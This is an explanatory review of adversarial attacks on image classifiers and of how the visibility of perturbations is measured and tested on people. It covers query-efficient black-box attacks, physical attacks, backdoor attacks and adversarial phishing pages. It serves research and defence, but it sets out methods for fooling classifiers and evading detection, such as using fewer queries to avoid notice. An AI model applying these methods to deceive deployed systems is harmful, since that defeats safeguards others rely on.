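Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on a hardened network at a fixed budget of 8/255. Seven steps using the network's own gradient cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Changes made on a separately trained copy cut it to 64.2%, and those made on a copy trained only on ordinary photographs cut it to 86.0%, a drop of just 1.3 points. Attacks often transfer much more easily to an ordinary network, so these figures are closer to a difficult case than a typical one.

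A stronger white-box attack does not always transfer better. When Mądry and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's objective function f, the white-box attack reduced accuracy to 46.8%, but the transferred version reduced it only to 78.7%. A change that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's.

Carlini and Wagner's search continues until the target label leads by a set margin, κ. They trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data, used one to find changes, and tested whether those changes fooled the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. A larger margin requires a larger change.

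### Asking the model for scores

Some systems return a score for every label. An attacker could alter one value in the image slightly, see how the scores change, and repeat this for every value to estimate the gradient. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that would take about 150,000 queries per step. Early score-based attacks reduced this number by testing random combinations of values, but they still needed many queries.

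*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) finds the change without using the gradient. It first adds thin vertical stripes of random colour to the image, using the full perturbation budget. It then picks a square at a random position, changes the perturbation there to another random colour and queries the model. It keeps the new square if the correct label's lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

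Squares work well because these networks scan an image through small windows, and a compact block fills more windows completely than scattered pixels do. When the researchers scattered the same number of changes at random, the average number of queries needed to fool the classifier ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, the attack needed an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against the older VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. These were untargeted attacks on undefended networks, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

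Score-based attacks sometimes beat white-box ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry's group had hardened against ℓ∞ changes, but they used ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5. Projected gradient descent with 100 restarts cut its accuracy to 36.0%, while the Square Attack cut it to 2.4%. The network's gradients were misleading, so its resistance to a gradient attack was poor evidence of robustness. This is one reason AutoAttack, a standard set of tests for defences, includes the Square Attack.

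### Asking only for labels

Many deployed systems return only a decision. A small change to the input usually leaves that decision the same, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope of the model's underlying score. The exception is at the decision boundary, where even a tiny change can alter the decision.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the first general method of this kind, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as heavy noise or a picture of something else. It then takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong, so the image gradually comes to resemble the original but is still misclassified.

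Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got more out of each answer. Their method first finds a point z on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a wrongly labelled image and the original. It then makes B small random nudges and averages them:

estimated direction = (1/B) Σ φ(z + r·u_b) · u_b

where u_b is a random direction, r is the size of the nudge, and φ is +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. Nudges towards the wrong side count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points roughly where the gradient would. The attacker steps in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and starts again.

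*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary exactly. If a change of a given size fools the model in one direction but not in another, the first direction is better.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compares several label-only attacks on ResNet-50. The table shows their results alongside those of the Square Attack. All the attacks are untargeted.

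| Method | What the model returns | Size of change | Median queries per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square Attack | Scores | ℓ∞ of about 13/255 | 11 |
| RayS | Label | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 |
| OPT | Label | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 |

The Square Attack had a larger budget than the two ℓ∞ attacks below it, which exaggerates the advantage of seeing scores. An ℓ2 change of 10 is fairly large, equivalent to shifting every value in the image by six or seven brightness steps. The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

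Speed is a small obstacle for attackers. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so a couple of thousand queries would take little more than a minute. Detection is a bigger obstacle, since a system can check for long runs of similar images. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, at least half of each attack's queries also returned the label the attacker was trying to avoid.

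### Changes that survive a new angle or light

All of these methods assume that the model receives exactly the values the attacker chose, but a camera changes those values. Moving the camera slightly or dimming the light alters nearly every pixel, so a perturbation designed for one exact image often stops working.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built these changes into the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an image x′ that works on average over many viewing conditions:

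maximise E[log P(target label | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Each t is a transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness. E is the average over a range of transformations the attacker chooses, d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that difference. At each step, the attacker draws a new random batch of transformations, calculates the gradient through each one, and moves the image in the average direction.

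Athalye and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 photographs with random target labels. They allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, together with shifts, rescaling, noise and changes in brightness. The classifier gave the target label for 96.4% of the transformed views and the correct label for 0.9%. It gave the correct label for 70.0% of the views of the unaltered photographs. The method also works on solid objects if the transformations include rendering the object from a random angle, and the group used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

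A change that has to work from many views usually has to be larger. Suppose a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1 is enough for any single view, but the best direction for each view is at right angles to all the others. The smallest perturbation that works for k views is then the sum of the k individual perturbations, which has size √k. Ten views would need a change about 3.2 times as large as one view would. Real views overlap, so the increase is normally smaller.

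Athalye and colleagues observed the same tendency. An image that only had to survive rotation needed less change than one that also had to survive shifts and rescaling, and solid objects generally needed more than flat images. The average difference per pixel was about a hundred times larger for their simulated objects than for their photographs. Some results looked the same as the originals, but others had visible patterns. No perturbation could survive processing that replaced every pixel with random noise.

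### Less information, larger changes

Making a larger change is the simplest way to compensate for a poor estimate of the gradient or for a camera that distorts the image. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used set of attack programs, explains that raising ε, the limit on the size of the change, makes a wrong answer more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the changes in recent research were usually large enough to see.

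In targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs, an attacker who knows less about the network can need a much larger change. Carlini and Wagner, with full access to Inception v3, needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.96. HopSkipJump, which used only the labels output by ResNet-50, still had a median change of 10.95 after 20,000 queries. The networks differ, so this elevenfold gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the attacker's knowledge.

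Attackers who don't know a model's internals can make up for some of that by sending more queries. On the small CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 to 10,000 label-only queries produced targeted changes about as small as those of white-box attacks. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median change fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 0.84 after 20,000. An attacker who doesn't mind the larger change can stop after 1,000 and send 19,000 fewer queries per image, which gives the system's owner far fewer chances to notice the attack.

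## How the visibility of a change is measured

An attack program may try thousands of perturbations on a single image, too many for a person to check each one. Researchers therefore limit a norm of the perturbation and assume that people won't notice a change whose norm is small enough.

Norms are a convenient way to measure a change, but for reasons that have nothing to do with eyesight. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, list the reasons why engineers have relied for more than 50 years on the mean squared error, which is the square of the ℓ2 norm divided by the number of values. It takes one multiplication and two additions per value, has no settings to choose, and has a gradient that an optimiser can easily follow. It is also widely used, so results are easy to compare. Norms also let researchers prove that some classifiers keep their answer for every change up to a given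 norm.

### What a norm leaves out

Wang and Bovik altered a photograph of Albert Einstein in several ways. Six of the versions had almost the same mean squared error, between 306 and 313, or a typical change of about 17.6 brightness steps per pixel. The versions with more contrast or brightness still looked good, while those with noise, heavy compression or blur looked badly damaged. Shifting the whole picture slightly to one side hardly affected how good it looked but raised the error to about 870.

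A norm depends only on the sizes of the changes to individual values, not on whether each value went up or down, where in the image it lies or what surrounds it. Two changes can therefore be the same size in every norm and still look different. Adding 20 brightness steps to every pixel makes a photograph slightly lighter, while adding 20 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 20 from the rest covers it in speckle.

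Gilmer and colleagues give a shift of one pixel as an example of a change that is subtle to a person but large in any norm. If a 32 by 32 colour image is black on the left half and white on the right, moving it one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 white pixels black, which changes 96 values from 1 to 0. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 size of √96 ≈ 9.8, compared with 1.74 for a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.

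Two images can look alike even when the norm of the difference between them is large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, show a small picture of a dog that a network labelled "cat" after a slight rotation and shift. The ℓ2 size of that change was at least 15.83, far above any usual limit. This matters for defences because networks hardened against norm-limited changes also fail on such images.

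### People misread images within the budget

A norm could still be useful if a small value guaranteed that an altered image looked like the original. Sharif and colleagues tested this in three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered only to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but in a way meant to mislead people as well.

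The first study used handwritten digits and the ℓ0 norm, which counts the pixels that differ. A member of the team made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's answers while editing. In the other two studies, which used CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers steered the attack towards images that kept or lost the original's structure, according to a measure called SSIM, while keeping the norm within the same limit.

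| Images and norm | Size of change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, ℓ0 | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The people who misread the digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). Their confidence was justified, because the changes had in effect produced a different digit. A defence that must keep the original label for every image within such a perturbation budget would have to mislabel that digit.

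The budgets Sharif and colleagues tested are fairly generous. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows about 25 brightness steps, three times the common 8/255, and an ℓ2 size of 6 is equivalent to moving every value by about 28 steps. They concede that people may be impossible to fool at lower limits. They claim only that the norm isn't what keeps published attacks hidden, not that those attacks are visible. Their test is also lenient on the attacker, because a person can label a picture correctly and still see that something is wrong with it.

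### Thresholds for single pixels

One alternative to a norm starts from the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. It varies across an image. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, use a formula in which the threshold T depends on L, the brightest value among a pixel and its eight neighbours:

T = 17(1 − √(L/127)) + 3 if L is at most 127

T = 3(L − 127)/128 + 3 if L is above 127

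The threshold is 20 brightness steps in black areas, 3 in mid-grey and 6 in white. By this formula, a change of eight steps is invisible only where L is below about 63. A uniform budget of 8/255 is therefore too large for most of a bright photograph and stricter than necessary in its shadows.

People also see a change more easily on a smooth wall than on gravel, and they are most sensitive to green and least to blue. Liu and colleagues therefore weight green about five times as heavily as blue, and divide each change by the variation in the surrounding pixels. Their attack, which keeps the total of these values low, fooled its target every time. They report, partly from a study with 60 participants, that attacks using their measure hide changes better than attacks using earlier pixel-by-pixel measures. *AdvJND* (2020) applies the same idea to gradient attacks, using a threshold for each pixel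 to decide where to put the perturbation.

### Structural similarity

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares small patches from the same place in two images. It multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of a patch, σ is the standard deviation of the patch's brightness, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, which is high when they are light and dark in the same places. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by numbers near zero. The score for the whole image is usually the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

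The formula gives different scores to the two changes of 20 steps that every norm treats as equal. In a patch with a mean of 100, adding 20 everywhere alters only the first term, and the score is 2 × 100 × 120/(100² + 120²) ≈ 0.98, ignoring the constants. Adding or subtracting 20 at random leaves the mean almost unchanged but adds variation unrelated to the picture, so the score is about 2σ²/(2σ² + 20²), where σ is the standard deviation of the original patch. That gives 0.67 for a textured patch with σ = 20 and 0.11 for a smooth one with σ = 5, which is consistent with people noticing changes more easily in smooth areas.

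SSIM has serious faults of its own. It gave the shifted pictures of Einstein about 0.40, lower than the heavily compressed version's 0.58, although the shift was much harder to see. Wang and Bovik describe a more elaborate version that corrects this. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.95 between two photographs that differed by a face swap between the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, but only 0.87 between the original photograph and a noisy copy of it. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives examples in which differences in colour barely affect the score.

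### Colour distance

Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large to people. The CIEDE2000 formula converts colours to a scale designed to match human vision and calculates how different they look. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual interpretation of the result: below 1 people can't see a difference, from 1 to 2 they can see one if they look closely, from 2 to 10 they see it at a glance, and above 10 the colours are simply different.

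Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, replaced the ℓ2 norm in Carlini and Wagner's attack with perceptual colour distance, accumulated over the image. With the largest search budget, both versions succeeded every time. The new version's changes were 37% larger in the ℓ2 norm and 76% larger in the ℓ∞ norm, but their total colour difference was 39% smaller. An attacker who cares about visible colour can therefore exceed a norm budget by a wide margin. The new attack was minimising colour difference, so the reduction doesn't by itself show that people noticed less.

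### Distances learned by networks

The most widely used of the newer measures is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It feeds both images to an image-recognition network and compares the activity of the network's internal units:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

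where φ(x) is the list of activations from several layers, rescaled so that no layer counts for more just because it is large. It is still an ℓ2 norm, but of the change in what the network computes rather than of the change in the pixels. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. Distances inside trained networks matched these judgements far better than SSIM did, even when the networks had learned without human labels. A network with random weights did much worse.

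How much perceptual measures improve on the ℓ2 norm depends on the test. *JLD* (2026) compares several measures on 387,603 pairs of photographs with ordinary distortions, where people clearly preferred one of the two. LPIPS agreed with people on 82.9% of the pairs, only slightly more than the 81.2% for a rescaled mean squared error, which ranks images exactly as the ℓ2 norm does. SSIM did worse than both, at 78.4%. Two newer measures, DISTS and JLD itself, reached about 93%.

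Attackers test a measure of visibility harder than ordinary distortions do, because they can search for images on which it is wrong. LPIPS is especially suspect because it uses a neural network to judge whether a change made to fool neural networks is visible.

### Attacks and defences that use LPIPS

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested LPIPS on adversarial images, including some from attacks designed to stay within an LPIPS limit. They showed people an original image and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated closely (r = 0.94) with the share of people who answered "different".

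That correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so it is weak evidence about any single image. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) compared 15 automatic measures with people's ratings of individual images from attacks that recolour or partly redraw a photograph. Even the best measure rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with those ratings. Participants judged each image without seeing the original, whereas LPIPS compares the two. Automatic measures may therefore be good enough to compare similar attacks, but an attacker can't use them to tell whether people will notice the change in a particular picture.

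Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS for defence, by training classifiers on images attacked within an LPIPS limit. They compared these classifiers with ones trained against norm-limited attacks, using photographs from 100 classes. In the table, "all five" is the share of images that a classifier got right under all five of these attacks: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, changes to JPEG-compressed data, warping and recolouring. The last column shows the share it got right under the strongest attack limited by LPIPS.

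| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack | All five | LPIPS attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

A better description of what people can see makes the defender's task more realistic, but also much harder. The classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes looks fairly robust when tested only with ℓ∞ changes, but almost useless when the attacker may also warp or recolour the image. Training with LPIPS more than doubled the accuracy under all five attacks, although it used none of them. However, the LPIPS-trained classifier was less accurate on unaltered images and got almost everything wrong under the LPIPS attack. In training, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated LPIPS with the classifier's own network, whereas they used AlexNet to set the attack's limit.

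### A definition based on ratings

Fazlija and colleagues define imperceptibility by what people report instead of by any calculation on pixels. Participants see one image at a time and rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack is imperceptible, within a tolerance Δ, if

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a person's rating, E is the average, x′ stands for altered images and x for unaltered ones. The comparison with unaltered images is necessary because people often suspect ordinary photographs, especially old or low-resolution ones.

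They set Δ at 0.2 after repeatedly drawing random groups of participants from their first three experiments and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied between groups. An attack therefore passes if its effect on the ratings is no larger than the differences that can arise between groups rating real images.

Fazlija and colleagues require an attack to pass an equivalence test, in which the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores between real and altered images has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose a small study finds that altered images score 0.15 lower than real ones, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.35. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the attack would fail the equivalence test because the true gap could easily exceed 0.2. If a larger study found the same gap with an interval from 0.12 to 0.18, the attack would pass, even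 though the difference is clearly real. None of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested passed.

The definition has a weakness for security purposes because it uses averages. Suppose real images average 0.9, and 95% of an attack's images also average 0.9, but everyone rates the other 5% at −2. The attack's average falls by only 0.05 × 2.9 ≈ 0.15, so it still counts as imperceptible. Using an average may be acceptable for an attacker who needs only one good image and can choose which to send, but not for one who sends a thousand and gets caught if a single one looks wrong.

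### The answer depends on the viewer

The main experiments gave people quite different tasks:

| Study | What people saw | What they had to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif and colleagues | One image at a time | Which of ten objects or digits it showed |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered version, one second each | Whether the two were the same |
| Fazlija and colleagues | One image at a time, about half of them altered | How real or modified it looked |

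If an attacker skilfully changed a parked car in a photograph from blue to red, people would still call it a car, so the photograph would pass the first test. They would spot the difference at once in the second test, but in the third they would probably suspect nothing, since red cars are common. In the terms used here, the altered photograph is imperceptible but not indistinguishable from the original. Anyone who has both files can subtract one from the other, which exposes even a change of a single brightness step.

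Gilmer and colleagues point out that time and motive also affect the result. One second per image leaves little chance to inspect the background. Fazlija and colleagues, however, told their participants how people commonly modify images, and admitted only those who picked out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. These participants are likely to notice more than someone scrolling through a website, and perhaps less than an investigator who has reason to suspect a particular picture.

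Screens are harder to control. Fazlija and colleagues excluded phones and tablets and tested for colour blindness, but resolution still varied between participants. Sharif and colleagues displayed each image at three sizes, because even an unaltered image is hard to judge when it is only 32 pixels wide. Some errors remain whatever the researcher does. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people called 4.1% of pairs of identical images different.

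The question can also be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether the viewer cares about colour or shape. They added a same-or-different test partly because it has a correct answer.

### Pictures that only the model recognises

A norm can also mislead at the other end of the scale. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual problem and looks for an image x′ that satisfies

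‖x′ − x‖₂ > ε and f(x′) = y

where f(x′) is the model's answer and y is the correct label of the original. The perturbation has to be large, and the model has to keep its answer. The method follows the gradient downwards, so that the model stays confident, and pushes the image back out whenever it comes within ε of the original.

The model kept the original label for CIFAR-10 photographs every time, with almost complete confidence, while the pictures turned into coloured noise. Borji tested a few people on the same images and on random noise of the same ℓ2 size.

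| ℓ2 size of change | 0 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People's accuracy | 85% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People's accuracy with random noise | 85% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

Only five people took part, and the 8% in the last column is one correct answer out of 12. Even so, the gap between people and the model is too large to be due to chance. The study is too small to show whether people find these images easier or harder to recognise than images with random noise, so Borji tested other networks in place of people, although networks are questionable substitutes in a study of how the two differ. A second classifier recognised 48.5% of the images at the largest size but only 14.5% of those with random noise, which suggests that the designed changes preserve some usable traces of the object. The result was reversed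 on larger photographs, where CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, recognised 33% of the designed images and 61% of the noisy ones.

A rotated image of a dog that people still recognise and an image of coloured noise that they don't are both about 16 away from their originals in the ℓ2 norm, so no limit ε on that distance could allow one and exclude the other.

Training the model to resist small changes didn't help. Borji attacked an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks, and the network kept its original label for every large-change image. This isn't surprising, because adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer when the image changes.

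## What people notice in experiments

Researchers often call their attacks imperceptible without testing whether people notice the changes. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 20 published attacks on six sets of images. (This is a different group from the designers of GreedyFool.) Ten of the attacks alter the image that the attacker wants the network to misread. The other ten are backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered images in the training data so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern.

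Computer science students at three institutions filled in 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 items. In one version, they saw each altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. In a second, they saw three ordinary images from the same set and then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The third version was the same as the second but without the three examples. All versions included some unaltered images to measure false alarms.

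| What participants saw | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image beside its original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| Single image, after three examples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Single image, no examples | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

The last column follows from the two before it:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of altered images flagged) − Φ⁻¹(share of unaltered images flagged)

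Sensitivity measures how well a person tells altered images from unaltered ones, and it is zero for someone who flags both equally often. Liu and colleagues had expected people without examples to be the weakest judges, but concluded that they weren't because the share of altered images flagged rose from 62.2% to 67.9%. However, these participants also flagged almost twice as many unaltered images, so they were more suspicious rather than more accurate.

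False alarms matter a great deal when altered images are rare. Suppose a moderator looks at 10,000 pictures, ten of them altered, and flags them at the rates in the last row. The moderator would catch about seven of the ten, but would also flag nearly 2,400 unaltered pictures. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on picture quality. It stayed below 5.5% for the larger ImageNet photographs but reached 48.8% for a set of coloured digits that look odd even when unaltered.

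For some attacks, the display made almost no difference. One attack adds a square patch, which participants flagged about 99% of the time in all three versions. The display mattered far more for a backdoor attack that uses an Instagram filter as its pattern. Participants spotted the filter 98.6% of the time when the original was beside the filtered picture, but found the filtered picture suspicious only 33% to 39% of the time when they saw it alone.

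The usual noise attacks fell in between. With a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that need one, people flagged 62.0% of the images when they saw the original alongside and 49.4% after seeing examples. The field's most common budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a change will go unnoticed. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, and people flagged only 23.3% of its images when they saw the original alongside. Many of these images were tiny and had been enlarged fourfold, and noise was harder to spot in detailed photographs than on plain backgrounds.

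The students took a median of only 91 seconds to judge 20 pairs, but they were paying attention. Liu and colleagues also tried 200 questionnaires on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers there said "different" for about half of the identical pairs and about half of the completely different ones. The researchers discarded those answers, which would have made it seem that people noticed every attack about half the time.

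### Small budgets and hidden patches

People fail to find the change when the budget is small enough. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes noise that people can add to photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning to imitate them. With three answers to choose from, volunteers identified the altered image 88.3% of the time at a budget of 16/255, but only 35% of the time at 4/255, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Detection doesn't depend only on the budget, however. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers who knew to look for changes flagged only 42% of altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

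A patch attack changes only one region of the image, usually with no limit on how much the pixels there can change, so most patches are easy to see. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tried to hide one that covers 14% of a photograph. Their method gives each possible position a score, which is higher where the network relies on that part of the picture for the correct label and where the texture is busy enough to hide a change. It then alters the chosen square step by step, with a penalty for changes in smooth areas. It moves red, green and blue together, so pixels get lighter or darker but keep roughly the same colour, and it stops once the network gives the attacker's label with 90% confidence.

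Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people 20 pairs of pictures, each with a clean one beside an altered one. Half of the altered pictures came from the new method and half from ordinary projected gradient descent, confined to a patch and limited to 16/255. Participants could answer that the left picture looked altered, the right one did, both did or neither did. They correctly picked out 4.2% of the patches made with the new method and 94.5% of the others.

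With ten pairs of each kind per person, those percentages correspond to about 12 and 265 correct answers out of 280, so chance can't explain the difference. All the participants had a background in machine learning and 82% knew about adversarial examples, which should have made them harder to fool than most people. But a small group of specialists is a poor guide to how the public would do. The mixture of pairs may also have helped the new attack, because participants who saw ten conspicuous patches could have learned to look for those and call everything else clean.

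The researchers were also testing their own attack against one they had chosen for comparison, though that doesn't make the result wrong. The paper introducing WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, reported from its own test that people seldom noticed the change. Liu and colleagues later found that WaNet was one of the two hardest to spot beside the original among the 20 attacks they tested, although people still flagged 28.5% of the warped images, against 5.2% of unaltered ones. The 4.2% for the hidden patch is the lowest detection rate in any of these studies, and it needs the same kind of check by another group.

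### Six attacks without a norm limit

In SCOOTER, the most careful check of this kind, Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that other groups had designed. Three change an image's colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to redraw parts of it. None limits the size of the change to individual pixels. They invited 599 people, of whom 346 remained after several rounds of screening. Each participant rated 50 real images and 50 images from one of the attacks on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real).

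| Attack | What it does | Success against the network | People's rating, real images | People's rating, altered images | GPT-4o's rating, altered images | Combined automatic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation everywhere | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 21 |
| cAdv | Recolours some regions | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 31 |
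| DiffAttack | Redraws, keeping the layout | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 21 |
| AdvPP | Redraws, staying close to the original's content | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | +0.50 | 17 |
| ACA | Redraws almost everything | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 11 |

No attack came close to the tolerance of 0.2. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images ranged from 1.1 for AdvPP to 2.7 for Natural Color Fool, on a scale 4 points long. The newer diffusion attacks mostly did better than the colour attacks, but SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, had the second-best rating for its altered images.

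AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the real images, whose ratings fell from about 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.7. Participants in those two experiments took around 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. An attacker can therefore gain something even from changes that people detect on average, because viewers start to doubt real images when they know that good fakes exist.

Fazlija and colleagues' table suggests that an attack's success against the network may correlate negatively with how well people accept its images, although they conclude that the two don't correlate. AdvPP fooled the network least often and people most often, while Natural Color Fool did the reverse. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success and people's ratings is −0.83. Six attacks are too few to establish a trend, but a trade-off would be unsurprising, since a larger change gives an attack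 more ways to fool the network.

The attacks probably looked worse because of the network they targeted. It was a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training, so fooling it took larger changes than fooling an ordinary network would have. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that two of the colour attacks produced stronger colours in their experiments than in the original papers' pictures. They suggest that either the hardened network required stronger changes or the original authors picked flattering examples. The results therefore show that these attacks are visible when used against a hardened network, but the same methods might be harder to notice against an undefended one.

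### Measures and models as stand-ins for people

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so a cheaper substitute would be useful. The combined score in the table is an attack's total points across eight automatic measures, where first place among the six attacks earns five points and last place earns none. Natural Color Fool has clearly the highest score, although people found it the most obvious attack, and AdvPP and ACA have the lowest.

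Most of the eight measures compare the full set of altered images with the full set of real ones. A set of garishly recoloured photographs can still contain the same variety of objects as the originals, so it may score well even if every picture looks wrong. Sample size may also have distorted the comparison. Fréchet distance, one of the eight, tends to be larger for small sets, and AdvPP, which had by far the fewest successful images, had the largest distance. TOPIQ, the measure that agreed best with people, scores each image separately, but it gave almost the same score to the attacks that people rated best and worst.

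GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can read images, came closer. Fazlija and colleagues gave it the same scale and much the same instructions, at less than a fifth of a US cent per image. It rated 95.8% of real images as real and recognised between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as more likely real than not. A researcher could use it to reject a crude attack cheaply, but it is least reliable for the subtlest attacks, where the researcher most needs to know what people would think.

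### Visible but unsuspicious changes

Every participant in SCOOTER was looking for signs of editing. In most real situations, people look at a picture or a web page for some other reason, and a change they can see may mean nothing to them. For example, anyone can see that a photograph has an Instagram filter on it, but people use filters all the time.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, measured people's suspicion directly. A phishing page imitates a well-known company's site to collect passwords or card numbers, and it has to get past detection software before it can deceive a person. The researchers trained a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, then got pages past it with four kinds of change: adding typos, adding a row of small images at the bottom, showing the password in plain text, and using a new background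 picture. They also used real criminals' pages that had got past a commercial detector in 2022.

The 470 participants, all from the United States, each judged 15 screenshots of pages in the style of brands such as PayPal and Google. Half of the participants saw seven legitimate pages and eight ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw seven legitimate pages, one page for each of the four laboratory changes, and four of the criminals' pages.

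| Phishing pages | Identified as phishing | Odds of a correct answer, relative to ordinary phishing | Comments that mention the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 51% | 1 | |
| Typos | 85% | 5.6 | 69 of 93 |
| Images at the bottom | 50–56% | 1.05 | 8 of 61 |
| Visible password | 50–56% | 1.2 | 11 of 137 |
| New background | 50–56% | 0.93 | 3 of 89 |
| Made by real criminals | 63% | 1.6 | |

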